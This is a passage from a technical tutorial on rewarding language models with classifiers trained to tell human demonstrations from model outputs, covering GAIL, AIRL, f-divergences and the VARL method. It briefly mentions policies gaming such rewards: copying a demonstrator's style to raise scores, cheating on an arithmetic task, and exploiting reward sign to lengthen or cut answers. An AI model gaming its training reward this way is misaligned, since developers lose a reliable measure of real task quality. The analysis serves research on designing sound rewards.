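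A harder problem arises when the demonstrator and the policy differ in ways unrelated to the task. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) paired GPT-4 demonstrations with much smaller models, GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They argue that GPT-4's choice of verbs or its formatting can dominate what the classifier learns. The classifier would then detect which model wrote an answer, not how well the answer meets the user's needs, and a policy could raise its score by copying GPT-4's style.

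A control experiment by Wiliński and colleagues gives some support to this worry. With the adult and child audiences pooled, their classifiers ranked a GPT-5.1 demonstration above an answer from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, 87.5% of the time. When the negatives also came from GPT-5.1, but without the instructions to write for a particular audience, the classifiers ranked the demonstration higher 67.6% of the time. Much of the original separation therefore seems to reflect which model wrote the answer.

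Sun and van der Schaar's remedy is to leave the demonstrations out of the classifier's training set. They first fine-tune the initial model π₀ on the demonstrations to obtain π_ft. They then train the classifier with samples from π_ft as positives and samples from π₀ as negatives. One model is a modified copy of the other, so the two share most of their habits. The best logit is

ln π_ft(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x)

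The researchers compared this classifier with two others, which used the demonstrations as positives and samples from either π₀ or π_ft as negatives. Each classifier picked the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, and separate, publicly available reward models rated the picks. The picks of the classifier trained on π_ft against π₀ got the highest ratings. With GPT-4 as judge, its picks beat the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers in 68% of comparisons on harmlessness and lost in 18%. On helpfulness, they won 93% and lost 3%. Against picks by a reward model trained on preference labels, they won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness.

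This choice of positives reduces the influence of authorship but doesn't remove it, because fine-tuning also teaches the model the demonstrators' style. The positives also include any mistakes the model has learned from the demonstrators. If fine-tuning moved the sky policy halfway to the human distribution, the best logits would be 0.69 for the wrong answer C and −0.54 for the thorough answer D, so C would still rank above D.

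A developer can compute this ratio exactly without a classifier, because π_ft and π₀ are both language models that assign a probability to any text. One pass through each model is enough. A trained classifier only approximates the ratio. The approximation may still rank answers better than the exact ratio, for example by ignoring small differences in token probabilities that add up over a long answer. That benefit would come from the classifier's limits rather than from the density ratio.

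### Features in place of whole texts

A feature map φ turns each answer into a simpler description z, such as its length or a summary. A classifier that reads only z has the best logit

ln p_H(z|x) − ln π(z|x)

where p_H(z|x) is the total human probability of all answers with description z, and π(z|x) is the same total for the policy. If z records only whether the answer is correct, the totals for the sky question are 0.85 and 0.95 for correct answers, and 0.15 and 0.05 for wrong ones. A, B and D all get −0.11 and C gets 1.10. The typo no longer affects the score, but the wrong answer still comes out on top.

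Only a map that discards information changes the ratio in this way. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, prove that any invertible map leaves the ratio unchanged. They use this to make estimation easier by first moving the two distributions closer together with an invertible network, then using a classifier to tell the transformed samples apart.

Developers who train language models usually want to discard some of the information in the samples. Damani and colleagues remove the model's reasoning from its bug fixes before the classifier reads them, because the human fixes have no reasoning and the classifier could otherwise identify every model answer immediately. For stories, another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, writes a description with at most three sentences under each of five headings: plot and structure, characterisation, coherence, style,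 and engagement and originality.

Damani and colleagues tested how much the description matters by training a story-writing model twice, once with a classifier that took the full stories as input and once with a classifier that took the descriptions. For the correctness check, a judge model compared each story with a human one. The policy won more of these comparisons during training when the classifier used descriptions, and its training was more stable. When the classifier used full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training.

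The full-text classifier was right to use length, because the ratio over texts depends on length if human and model stories differ in it. The descriptions replaced that ratio with one that depends much less on length. Some dependence remains because the model that wrote the descriptions was told to say, under the style heading, whether the story is concise or repetitive. It was also told to give opinions on coherence and originality, so the classifier received that model's judgements of quality along with the content. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of hiding length from the benefit of adding those judgements.

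Wiliński and colleagues reduce each answer to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from 1 to 10, which the model Gemma-3-27B assigns
- five topic proportions, from a statistical model that groups words by how they occur together
- the answer's length in tokens

Their classifier is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. A developer can read off each term's weight, but the classifier cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a right one of the same length and topic unless Gemma gives them different scores.

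The classifier's simple form also limits what it can estimate. Its logit can equal the log ratio of the features only if that log ratio is a quadratic function of them, as it is for two normal distributions. Wiliński and colleagues show that an output of 0.5 for every answer is optimal exactly when each of the 44 terms has the same average over the demonstrations as over the policy's answers. The two sets of answers could still differ in other ways, including in how the eight features are distributed.

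The features in *TAD* omit even more. They are the robot arm's eight joint positions at a single moment, and include nothing about the objects the robot is supposed to move. An arm that goes through the right positions without picking anything up would get the same score as one that completes the task.

### Checklist

Each row changes one condition and leaves the others as in the proof.

| Choice | Best possible logit |
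|---|---|
| n_H human and n_model model answers | ln r + ln(n_H/n_model) |
| Prompt has share h(x) of human examples and g(x) of model examples | ln r + ln h(x) − ln g(x) |
| Targets of 0.9 and 0.1 | logit of 0.1 + 0.8 D*, between −2.20 and 2.20 |
| Targets of 0.9 and 0 | logit of 0.9 D*, at most 2.20 |
| Sampling at temperature T | ln p_H minus the log-probability of the answer at temperature T |
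| Replay buffer with weights w_k | ln p_H − ln Σ_k w_k π_k |
| Only passing model answers, pass rate a(x) | ln r + ln a(x) if the answer passes; +∞ if it fails and people give it |
| Fine-tuned model's samples against initial model's | ln π_ft − ln π₀ |
| Feature map φ, with z = φ(y) | ln p_H(z given x) − ln π(z given x) |

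## Turning the classifier's output into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, and a developer can compute several from the same classifier: the logit, the output D, its logarithm ln D, the quantity −ln(1 − D), or the density ratio r = D/(1 − D). With the best possible classifier, each of them depends only on r. For the sky question they are:

| Reward | A: short and correct | B: casual, with a typo | C: confidently wrong | D: thorough |
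|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit = ln r | −0.18 | 1.79 | 1.10 | −1.79 |
| −ln(1 − D) = ln(1 + r) | 0.61 | 1.95 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| ln D | −0.79 | −0.15 | −0.29 | −1.95 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| r | 0.83 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 0.17 |

All five rewards rise with r, so they rank the answers in the same order, and a developer who only wants the best of several candidates could use any of them. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores matter too. Under r, B scores 5.17 more than A, and A scores 0.67 more than the thorough answer. Under ln D, those gaps are 0.63 and 1.16. Using r mainly favours what people write more often than the policy does, while using ln D mainly discourages what they write less often. To say exactly what each reward does to the policy, we need a family of distances between distributions.

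### f-divergences

Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence between the human distribution and the policy is

D_f(p_H‖π) = Σ π(y|x) f(r(x, y))

The density ratio averages 1 over the policy's answers. Because f is convex, the average of f(r) is at least f(1), so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide. Several familiar measures belong to the family:

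- f(u) = u ln u gives KL(p_H‖π), which supervised fine-tuning reduces.
- f(u) = −ln u gives KL(π‖p_H).
- f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives the total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.
- f(u) = ½[u ln u − (1 + u) ln((1 + u)/2)] gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of KL(p_H‖m) and KL(π‖m), where m is the midpoint distribution.

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed how to train an image generator on any member of this family using only samples. Their argument starts from the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangents. If u is some estimate of r, then

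f(r) ≥ f(u) + f′(u)(r − u) = r f′(u) − [u f′(u) − f(u)]

Multiply both sides by π(y|x) and sum over answers. Since π times r is p_H, the first term on the right becomes an average over human answers:

D_f(p_H‖π) ≥ E_human[T] − E_policy[f*(T)]

Here T = f′(u) is the test function, and f*(T) = u f′(u) − f(u) is the convex conjugate of f at T. A developer can estimate both averages from samples without knowing either distribution. The tangent touches the curve only at u = r, so the best test function is T = f′(r), and training T to maximise the right-hand side yields both the divergence and the ratio. For any other estimate u of the ratio, the bound is below the true divergence by the Bregman divergence between r and u, averaged over the policy.

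### What the classifier's loss measures

The ordinary classifier is the special case T = ln D and f*(T) = −ln(1 − D), which makes the right-hand side the classification loss with its sign reversed. The earlier result for the lowest loss then follows directly from the formula for D*. Since D* = p_H/(2m), the average of −ln D* over human answers is ln 2 − KL(p_H‖m). The average of −ln(1 − D*) over the policy's answers is ln 2 − KL(π‖m). With equally many texts of each kind,

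lowest average loss = ln 2 − JS(p_H, π)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this result in their 2014 paper.

For the sky question, the two KL divergences are 0.112 and 0.117, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.114 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The lowest average loss is 0.579, compared with 0.693 for a classifier that always outputs 0.5. The divergence can't exceed ln 2, which it reaches when the demonstrators and the policy never give the same answer.

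A worse classifier has a higher loss on new texts and so underestimates the divergence. If it estimated B's ratio as 3 instead of 6, as in the earlier example, the divergence estimate would fall to 0.108.

Accuracy measures a different divergence in the family, the total variation (TV). The most accurate classifier labels an answer human when r exceeds 1, which here means B and C. It correctly labels 45% of the human answers and 90% of the policy's, for an average of 67.5%, so even this classifier mislabels about a third of the answers. In general, the best accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, and here TV is 0.35.

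### The reward that lowers a given divergence

Suppose an update changes the policy's probability of each answer by a small amount δ(y), with the changes summing to zero. Differentiating π f(p_H/π) with respect to π gives f(r) − r f′(r), so the divergence changes by

−Σ δ(y) [r f′(r) − f(r)]

If the classifier stays fixed during the update, the expected reward changes by Σ δ(y) R(x, y). The update that raises the expected reward fastest is therefore also the one that lowers the divergence fastest if

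R(x, y) = r f′(r) − f(r) + constant

The constant has no effect because the changes sum to zero. The rest is f*(T) at the best test function, and this term is the only part of the bound that depends on the policy's samples. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) expresses the policy's objective in the same way.

For KL(p_H‖π), f(u) = u ln u, and the formula gives r(ln r + 1) − r ln r = r. For KL(π‖p_H), f(u) = −ln u, and it gives ln r − 1, the logit minus a constant. The same calculation for the other rewards completes the table:

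| Reward | Divergence it lowers | Reward as r falls to 0 | Reward as r grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit | KL(π‖p_H) | falls without limit | grows like ln r |
| −ln(1 − D) | 2 JS(p_H, π) | approaches 0 | grows like ln r |
| ln D | 2 KL(m‖p_H) | falls without limit | approaches 0 |
| D | KL(p_H‖m) | approaches 0 | approaches 1 |
| r | KL(p_H‖π) | approaches 0 | grows in proportion to r |

The factors of 2 change only the step size, unless there is a KL penalty, in which case they also change how much a given β restrains the policy.

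Differentiating the formula gives R′(r) = r f″(r). Any reward that rises smoothly with the density ratio therefore lowers some f-divergence, though not necessarily a named one. If the reward falls over some range of ratios, the corresponding f is not convex, so it does not define an f-divergence.

All of this holds only for one small update. Arenz and Neumann point out that the reward is specific to the current policy and can quickly become invalid if the policy changes too much. In the sky example, a policy that maximised any of the five fixed rewards without a KL penalty would end up always giving answer B.

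### GAIL's reward and the logarithm of D

The reward −ln(1 − D) comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016 as a method for learning control tasks from demonstrations. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied GAIL to language models with a reward for every token. They had to start from a supervised fine-tuned model when using T5, and found training very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. They label the policy's text 1, so in their notation the reward is −ln D. A developer who copied that formula but labelled human text 1 would reward the policy for text that the classifier easily recognises as the model's.

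GAIL's reward gives little guidance when the policy is far from the demonstrators. For two answers with log ratios of −5 and −10, the rewards are 0.007 and 0.00005, so the policy gains almost nothing by moving from the second to the first. With ln D, the rewards are −5.01 and −10.00. Goodfellow and colleagues had recommended ln D for training image generators for this reason, and many researchers took it to be a way to get stronger gradients towards the same goal.

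Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) proved in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* that the goal changes too, from minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence to minimizing KL(m‖p_H). Both divergences are zero when the model matches the data exactly, but their minima differ if the model cannot match the data. To check this, they fitted a single bell curve to data from a mixture of two. Training with each objective ended near the minimum of the corresponding divergence.

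Wiliński and colleagues chose ln D for their language models, but they caution that the argument about stronger gradients applies to a generator through which the classifier's gradient can flow. It doesn't establish an advantage when the policy learns from sampled rewards. The small differences in GAIL's reward are a matter of scale, and some reinforcement learning algorithms correct for this by dividing the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation.

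### Avoiding rare texts or covering common ones

A policy that can represent any distribution would reach p_H under all five rewards, given a perfect classifier at every step. A limited policy will differ from p_H, either by leaving out some of what people write or by covering all of it and also producing texts that people rarely write.

Suppose a limited model could follow only one of two policies when answering the sky question. The narrow policy gives answer A 94% of the time, and B, C and the thorough answer 2% of the time each. The spread policy gives A 30% of the time, B 20%, C 10% and the thorough answer 40%, so it covers the common human answers but gives the thorough one eight times as often as people do.

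| Reward | Divergence | Narrow policy | Spread policy | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit | KL(π‖p_H) | 0.48 | 0.56 | narrow |
| −ln(1 − D) | JS(p_H, π) | 0.14 | 0.10 | spread |
| ln D | KL(m‖p_H) | 0.10 | 0.18 | narrow |
| D | KL(p_H‖m) | 0.109 | 0.118 | narrow |
| r | KL(p_H‖π) | 0.84 | 0.33 | spread |

The logit and ln D penalise texts that people rarely write, and these penalties have no limit. The reward r can instead be enormous for an answer that people give but the policy almost never does, which pushes the policy to cover everything that humans write. GAIL's reward lies between these extremes.

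In this comparison D slightly favours the narrow policy, which may be surprising because KL(p_H‖m) looks like a milder version of KL(p_H‖π). The midpoint distribution m contains half of p_H, so omitting a human answer altogether adds at most ln 2 times that answer's probability under p_H to KL(p_H‖m). The reward never exceeds 1, however large the ratio becomes. The difference is small enough that a different pair of policies could reverse it.

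The preference also appears in the first training step. Suppose the original policy stores one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Every reward lowers the score of the thorough answer. Under ln D, 67% of the compensating increase goes to A, which the policy already gives more often than people do. The share is 50% under the logit, 46% under D and 14% under GAIL's reward. Under r, A's score falls, and the expected changes in the four scores are proportional to p_H − π, as in supervised fine-tuning.

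Experiments on simple data agree with this analysis. When Nowozin and colleagues fitted one bell curve to a mixture of two, the best fit had a standard deviation of 1.83 under KL from data to model and a narrower 1.63 under the reverse divergence. Each trained model also scored best on the divergence it had trained on. Shannon and colleagues suggest that the tendency toward narrow fits explains why image generators trained with ln D often make convincing pictures with little variety. They did not see substantial narrowing in StyleGAN, a strong image generator trained this way, so other parts of the training can offset the tendency.

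### Combining the classifier with an automatic check

Damani and colleagues call their method VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. Only an answer that passes their correctness check gets a reward, which is some function g of the classifier's output:

R(x, y) = pass(x, y) × g(D(x, y))

where pass is 1 or 0. The average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average of g(D), and Damani and colleagues derive two requirements from this product. The average of g(D) should be positive, because otherwise a higher pass rate would lower the total. The reward should also be bounded, so that a few extreme scores cannot overwhelm the check or make the gradient estimates very noisy.

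The logit fails the first requirement. In the sky example, the wrong answer C would get zero, while the correct answers A and D would get −0.18 and −1.79, so training would favour the wrong answer over two correct ones. Adding a constant to g would now change the update, since only passing answers receive it. But no constant would guarantee that every passing answer scores above zero, because the logit has no lower limit.

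Damani and colleagues compare four transforms and choose the last, g(D) = D. The right-hand column adds the divergence from the fixed-classifier calculation:

| g | Average positive | Bounded | Divergence that Damani and colleagues name | Divergence lowered with the classifier fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit | no | no | KL(π‖p_H) | KL(π‖p_H) |
| ln(1 + r) | yes | no | one-sided Jensen–Shannon, KL(π‖m) | Jensen–Shannon |
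| √r | yes | no | squared Hellinger | squared Hellinger |
| D | yes | yes | Vincze–Le Cam | KL(p_H‖m) |

The squared Hellinger distance sums the squared differences between the square roots of the two probabilities. The Vincze–Le Cam divergence is

Δ(p_H, π) = Σ (p_H − π)² / (p_H + π)

With g(D) = D, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, but only slightly higher if the correct answer looks unlike human text. For the sky question, the four rewards are 0.45, 0.86, 0 and 0.14, and the average over the policy's answers is 0.36. The thorough answer scores below that average, so training still makes it less likely. An answer with a ratio of 1,000 would get a reward of 0.999 under D, 6.9 under ln(1 + r) and 31.6 under √r.

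One step in the derivation is approximate. Damani and colleagues multiply the pass rate by the average of g(D) over all the policy's answers, which in this example gives 0.95 × 0.396 = 0.376 instead of the exact 0.358. The product is exact only if the average covers passing answers alone, or if passing is independent of the classifier's score. The two requirements still hold after this correction.

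Damani and colleagues also tested adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. Adding worked about as well for bug fixing but much worse on the arithmetic task in which a model could cheat, because a cheating answer still received the reward for passing even when the classifier detected it.

### Two names for the same reward

The last two columns of the table differ for D because they answer different questions. Damani and colleagues evaluate the expected reward. Without the correctness check, it is

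Σ π(y|x) D*(x, y) = ½ − ¼ Δ(p_H, π)

For the sky question, Δ is 0.416 and the expected reward is 0.396. When each policy is scored by its own best classifier, a policy with a higher expected reward has a smaller Vincze–Le Cam divergence.

However, the policy affects this sum in two ways, because it determines how often each answer occurs and also appears in D*'s denominator, p_H + π. A policy-gradient update treats the classifier's scores as fixed, so it accounts for only the first effect. For any reward g(r), the full derivative of the expected reward with respect to π is g(r) − r g′(r), while the update uses g(r). For D, the full derivative is D². A developer who wanted each update to lower the Vincze–Le Cam divergence as fast as possible would therefore use D² as the reward. With D as the reward, the update lowers KL(p_H‖m).

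The two readings agree for the logit, where r g′(r) is the constant 1, and for √r, where it is half of g. They differ most for r itself. The expected value of r is 1 for any policy that can produce every human answer, so judged by its expected reward, such a policy has nothing to improve, but the update still lowers KL(p_H‖π). Shannon and colleagues found the same confusion in earlier work on image generators, where researchers had matched the value of an objective instead of its gradient and so attributed the wrong divergence to ln D.

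For D the difference matters little, since D and D² both rise with r and both divergences are zero when the policy matches the demonstrators. It matters more for FAIRL, an imitation method that aims to minimize KL(p_H‖π) with the reward −r ln r. The expected value of this reward is −KL(p_H‖π), as intended, but the reward itself peaks at r = 0.37 and falls as r increases further. For the sky question, the reward is 0.15 for A, −10.75 for B, −3.30 for C and 0.30 for the thorough answer. With the classifier fixed, a small update would lower the probability of B, which the policy already gives too rarely.

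*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* reports that FAIRL performed poorly on both arcade games and simulated robot tasks, and attributes this to the steep, unbounded fall in the reward at high ratios. FAIRL probably also performed poorly because its update goes in the wrong direction near r = 1.

### The sign of the reward and the length of the answer

Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing when the policy gets one reward for a complete answer, except in the gated case. It does have an effect when every token gets a reward, because the constant is then added more times for a longer answer.

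If a policy already matches the demonstrators, D is 0.5 at every token. GAIL's reward is then 0.69 per token, which totals 14 for a 20-token answer and 139 for a 200-token answer. Training on the total would favour long answers even though the classifier cannot distinguish the policy's text from human text. With ln D as the reward, each token gets −0.69, so training would favour stopping early. The logit is zero at every token, so it favours neither long nor short answers.

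*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes this bias in simulated robots and traces it to the end of an episode, after which the learner implicitly gets zero reward at every step. Zero is worse than any positive reward, so a learner whose rewards are all positive avoids ending the episode. If its rewards are all negative, it ends the episode as soon as it can, because zero is better.

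Their smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second path goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. A classifier trained on these two paths outputs 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, 0 for the step back, and 2/3 for the step to the goal, so GAIL's rewards are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the direct path earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. Although the classifier gives the step back the lowest possible score, the loop earns more because it collects the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice.

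The reward's sign can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that output 0.5 for every input and trained a simulated hopping robot on GAIL's reward. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained by supervised imitation. On this task the robot earns its score partly by staying upright, which any constant positive reward encourages. On a robot-arm task that required finishing quickly, GAIL's reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations.

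Their remedy is to continue every episode, human and simulated, with an explicit "finished" state that the classifier also scores. If D is 0.5 both before and after the task ends, GAIL's reward is 0.69 both times, so the agent loses no reward by finishing. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires the developer to modify the environment to add the extra states.

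Using the logit as the reward does not always avoid the problem. Early in training the classifier easily recognises the learner's behaviour, so most logits are negative and, as Kostrikov and colleagues observe, robots learn to end their episodes early. For language models, the outcome depends on which logit the developer uses. The per-token terms derived earlier add up to the log ratio of the whole answer. The end marker is also a token with its own term, so stopping early gets a proper score. If the developer instead rewards each token with the logit of the whole partial answer, the first token's term counts again at every later token. In the earlier example, in which the policy gave each of 200 tokens a probability 5% too high, the per-token terms sum to −9.8. The logits of the partial answers sum to about −980, compared with about −10 for the first 20 tokens alone, so the policy has a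 strong incentive to stop early.

Damani and colleagues and Wiliński and colleagues both give a single reward per answer, so the sign of their rewards creates no such bias.

### Searching for a better reward

Most of these rewards come from a divergence that someone chose in advance. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* instead searched for a reward by its results. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly received the code of two reward functions with their scores and wrote a new one. The researchers trained a player for the small arcade game SpaceInvaders with each candidate and measured how far its behaviour ended up from the expert's. After 200 candidates, the best was

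R = ½ σ(ℓ) [tanh(ℓ) + 1]

where ℓ is the logit. Since ½[tanh(ℓ) + 1] equals σ(2ℓ), the formula is D multiplied by a steeper version of D. It gives the four answers to the sky question 0.19, 0.83, 0.68 and 0.004.

In SpaceInvaders, this reward brought the player's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL's reward did and raised the game score by 12.5%. It also beat the established rewards on two other arcade games. On five simulated robot tasks, it had the best average, but its median was slightly below that of AIRL, a method that uses the logit and builds the policy's probabilities into the classifier. The new reward's advantage over GAIL's depended on how the classifier was regularised. It had the higher overall score under three of the five methods tested, and GAIL's did under the other two.

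The arcade results fit the explanation based on the reward's sign. The logit and ln D did badly on the arcade games, and the paper suggests that their mostly negative rewards led the players to end games early. The robot tasks ran for a fixed 1,000 steps, so that incentive was absent, and the logit did slightly better than GAIL's reward on them.

The paper attributes the new reward's success to its behaviour at low ratios. Most logits during training lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that the researchers associate with nearly random play. At a logit of −2, GAIL's reward is still 0.13, or 18% of its value at zero, while the new reward is 0.002, less than 1% of its value at zero. In a comparison of three bounded rewards on SpaceInvaders, the new one did best, σ(2ℓ) came second and plain D came last. The choice among rewards that are positive and bounded, as Damani and colleagues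 require, can therefore affect the outcome, though no one has run this comparison on language models.

The new reward rises with the density ratio everywhere, so by the rule R′(r) = r f″(r), training on it lowers an f-divergence if the classifier is optimal and stays fixed during each small update. This contradicts the paper's claim that the reward corresponds to no valid f-divergence and so lacks theoretical guarantees. The divergence has no established name, and the search found the reward without using it.

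## Recovering a reward that does not change with the policy

All the rewards in the previous section depend on the density ratio, so they change whenever the policy does. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, the ratio is 1 and the logit is zero for every answer. The classifier is then useless for training a second model or ranking candidates. But a language model can compute its own probability for any answer, and a developer can use that probability to remove the policy's effect from the score.

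### Removing the policy's probability

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, gave the classifier a fixed form:

D(x, y) = exp f(x, y) / [exp f(x, y) + π(y|x)]

The developer computes π(y|x) from the policy and trains only f, a network with an unbounded output. (This f has nothing to do with the convex function in an f-divergence.) Dividing D by 1 − D gives

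logit = f(x, y) − ln π(y|x)

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, so the best logit is still ln p_H − ln π. The two ln π terms cancel, which leaves

f*(x, y) = ln p_H(y|x)

The only change to an ordinary classifier is one subtraction before the sigmoid. For the sky question:

| Answer | Logit | ln π | f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | −0.18 | −0.51 | −0.69 |
| B: correct but casual, with a typo | 1.79 | −3.00 | −1.20 |
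| C: confidently wrong | 1.10 | −3.00 | −1.90 |
| D: correct and thorough | −1.79 | −1.20 | −3.00 |

If training moves the policy halfway to the human distribution, the policy gives B with probability 0.175. B's logit falls to 0.54 and its ln π rises to −1.74, so f* is still −1.20. Finn and colleagues expected training to be more stable because f* does not depend on the policy.

Answer A ranks third by logit but first by f*, because f* ranks answers only by how often people give them. The wrong answer C still scores higher than the thorough answer, but by 1.10 instead of 2.89.

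This is the identity behind noise-contrastive estimation, with the policy as the noise. It requires the developer to subtract the log-probability under the distribution the negatives really came from. In the earlier replay example, the policy has reached the human distribution, but half of the negatives come from the original policy. B's best logit is 0.54. Adding the current policy's ln 0.30 gives the wrong value, −0.66, while adding the mixture's ln 0.175 gives the correct one, −1.20. Finn and colleagues likewise use a mixture of the past policies' densities when they reuse old samples. For a language model, this means storing each old policy or scoring every text with it before it is discarded.

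Adding ln π to the classifier's logit is fragile for long answers. If the policy gives each of an answer's 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, ln π is about −45. If a trained classifier's logits stay within 5 of zero, the sum mostly reflects the policy's own probabilities. Building the subtraction of ln π into the classifier does not remove the difficulty, since f then has to learn values near −45 with an error of no more than 1 or 2.

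### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The maximum-entropy version of inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, assumes that demonstrators give better answers exponentially more often:

p(y|x) = exp R(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp R(x, y′)

It then chooses the reward R that makes the demonstrations most likely. The partition function Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Suppose the rewards for A, B, C and the thorough answer are 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to Z = 20. Dividing each by Z gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which match the human column.

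For real prompts no one can compute the sum, but importance sampling can estimate it. The developer samples answers from the policy and averages exp(R(x, y))/π(y|x). In the example, each A contributes 16.7, each B 120, each C 60 and each thorough answer 3.3. The long-run average is 20, but a small sample with no B or C would give about 12. Sampling from an equal mixture of human and policy answers, and dividing exp(R(x, y)) by the mixture's density instead, narrows the contributions to between 5.7 and 34. Guided cost learning, an earlier robotics algorithm by Finn, Levine and Abbeel, adds demonstrations to its samples for this reason. Because p_H is unknown, it uses a rough estimate of the demonstrations' density in the weights.

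Finn and colleagues proved that their classifier does the same calculation. When f = R − ln Z, where R is a network and ln Z is a trained bias, the value of Z that minimises the classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate, with the current model p_θ = exp(R)/Z replacing p_H in the weights. At that value, the gradient for R equals the gradient of guided cost learning's sampled objective.

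The sampled gradient is not quite the gradient of the true likelihood. For one answer, raising R changes the log-likelihood of the demonstrations at the rate

p_H − p_θ

and lowers the classification loss at the rate

p_H − p_θ × (p_H + π)/(p_θ + π)

The two gradients agree when p_θ equals p_H. Suppose instead that R starts at zero for all four answers to the sky question. The true Z is 4, but the value that minimises the classification loss is about 3.4. The likelihood gradient for the wrong answer C is −0.10, and the classifier's is −0.02. Arenz and Neumann object on these grounds to the standard justification of AIRL, a later method built on the same classifier, because the gradients coincide only once training has converged and the policy matches the demonstrations. The equivalence therefore does not prove that training will reach this point, only that it can end there.

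The policy's side of the argument is exact. Finn and colleagues train the policy to minimise ln(1 − D) − ln D, which means maximising the logit:

E[f(x, y) − ln π(y|x)] = E[f(x, y)] + entropy of π

With f at its optimum, this equals −KL(π‖p_H), which reaches its maximum of zero when the policy matches the human distribution. The term ln π must be recomputed as the policy changes. If the logit is frozen, the best policy for the sky question always gives answer B, as in the previous section. With ln π recomputed, that policy gets −1.20, compared with −0.50 for the original policy. The entropy term is also necessary, because a policy that maximised f alone would always give answer A.

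Arenz and Neumann used this recomputation to justify AIRL differently. If the classifier is optimal, an update of any size that raises the objective brings the policy closer to the demonstrators in KL(π‖p_H), whereas the ordinary adversarial argument covers only small updates.

### Scale and the prompt constant

Suppose that demonstrators do choose answers with probability proportional to exp(R/T), where the temperature T measures how loosely they follow their own reward. Then

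f*(x, y) = R(x, y)/T − ln Z(x)

The classifier thus recovers their reward up to an unknown scale and a constant for each prompt. Rewards of 23, 18, 11 and 0 at a temperature of 10 would produce almost the same human column as the rewards above, and no number of demonstrations could distinguish the two cases.

As with preference-trained rewards, the prompt constant means that scores can't be compared between prompts. If a request for a poem has 1,000 equally good answers and demonstrators choose evenly among them, each gets f* = −6.91. The only acceptable answer to a factual question gets f* = 0, even though it is no better than any of the poems.

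The recovered reward depends heavily on the assumption that people choose answers with probability exp(R)/Z. Demonstrations for a single prompt can never contradict this assumption, because any set of positive probabilities has that form with R = ln p. People may seldom write the thorough answer because it takes longer, and may write the wrong one because they believe it. The formula treats both as preferences, and it doesn't establish whether the answers people are more likely to write are better.

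A more direct objection for language models is that supervised fine-tuning also estimates ln p_H(y|x), without a classifier. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who can compute π can also use maximum likelihood, but they argue that a scoring function is easier to make flexible than a model that must also generate samples. Training a limited policy on that score with the entropy term also lowers KL(π‖p_H), which favours avoiding rare texts over covering common ones. The argument is weaker when the policy is a large language model, which is already very flexible.

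### Scoring single steps

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments with Finn and colleagues' classifier. With 50 demonstrations per task, it failed on all but the simplest of four simulated control tasks. They found that a classifier of whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor signal. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), scores one action a at a time, given the state s in which the agent takes it:

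D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)]

The policy's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), as in the paper's Algorithm 1. The paper's summary of Finn and colleagues reverses the sign, and a developer who copied it would train the policy to produce samples that the classifier can easily tell from human demonstrations.

When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and f*(s, a) is the log-probability that the expert takes action a in state s. In the maximum-entropy model, this is also the expert's *advantage*, the value of taking action a in state s minus the value V(s) of the state itself, where values count future rewards and entropy. For text, the state is the prompt with the tokens so far, or prefix, and the action is the next token. Answer C's opening "Because" gets ln 0.65 = −0.43 and its wrong explanation gets ln 0.231 = −1.47, so f* for the whole answer is their sum, −1.90.

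Before the policy matches the expert, f contains another term. Arenz and Neumann show that the best f is

ln p_H(a|s) + ln [p_H(s)/π(s)]

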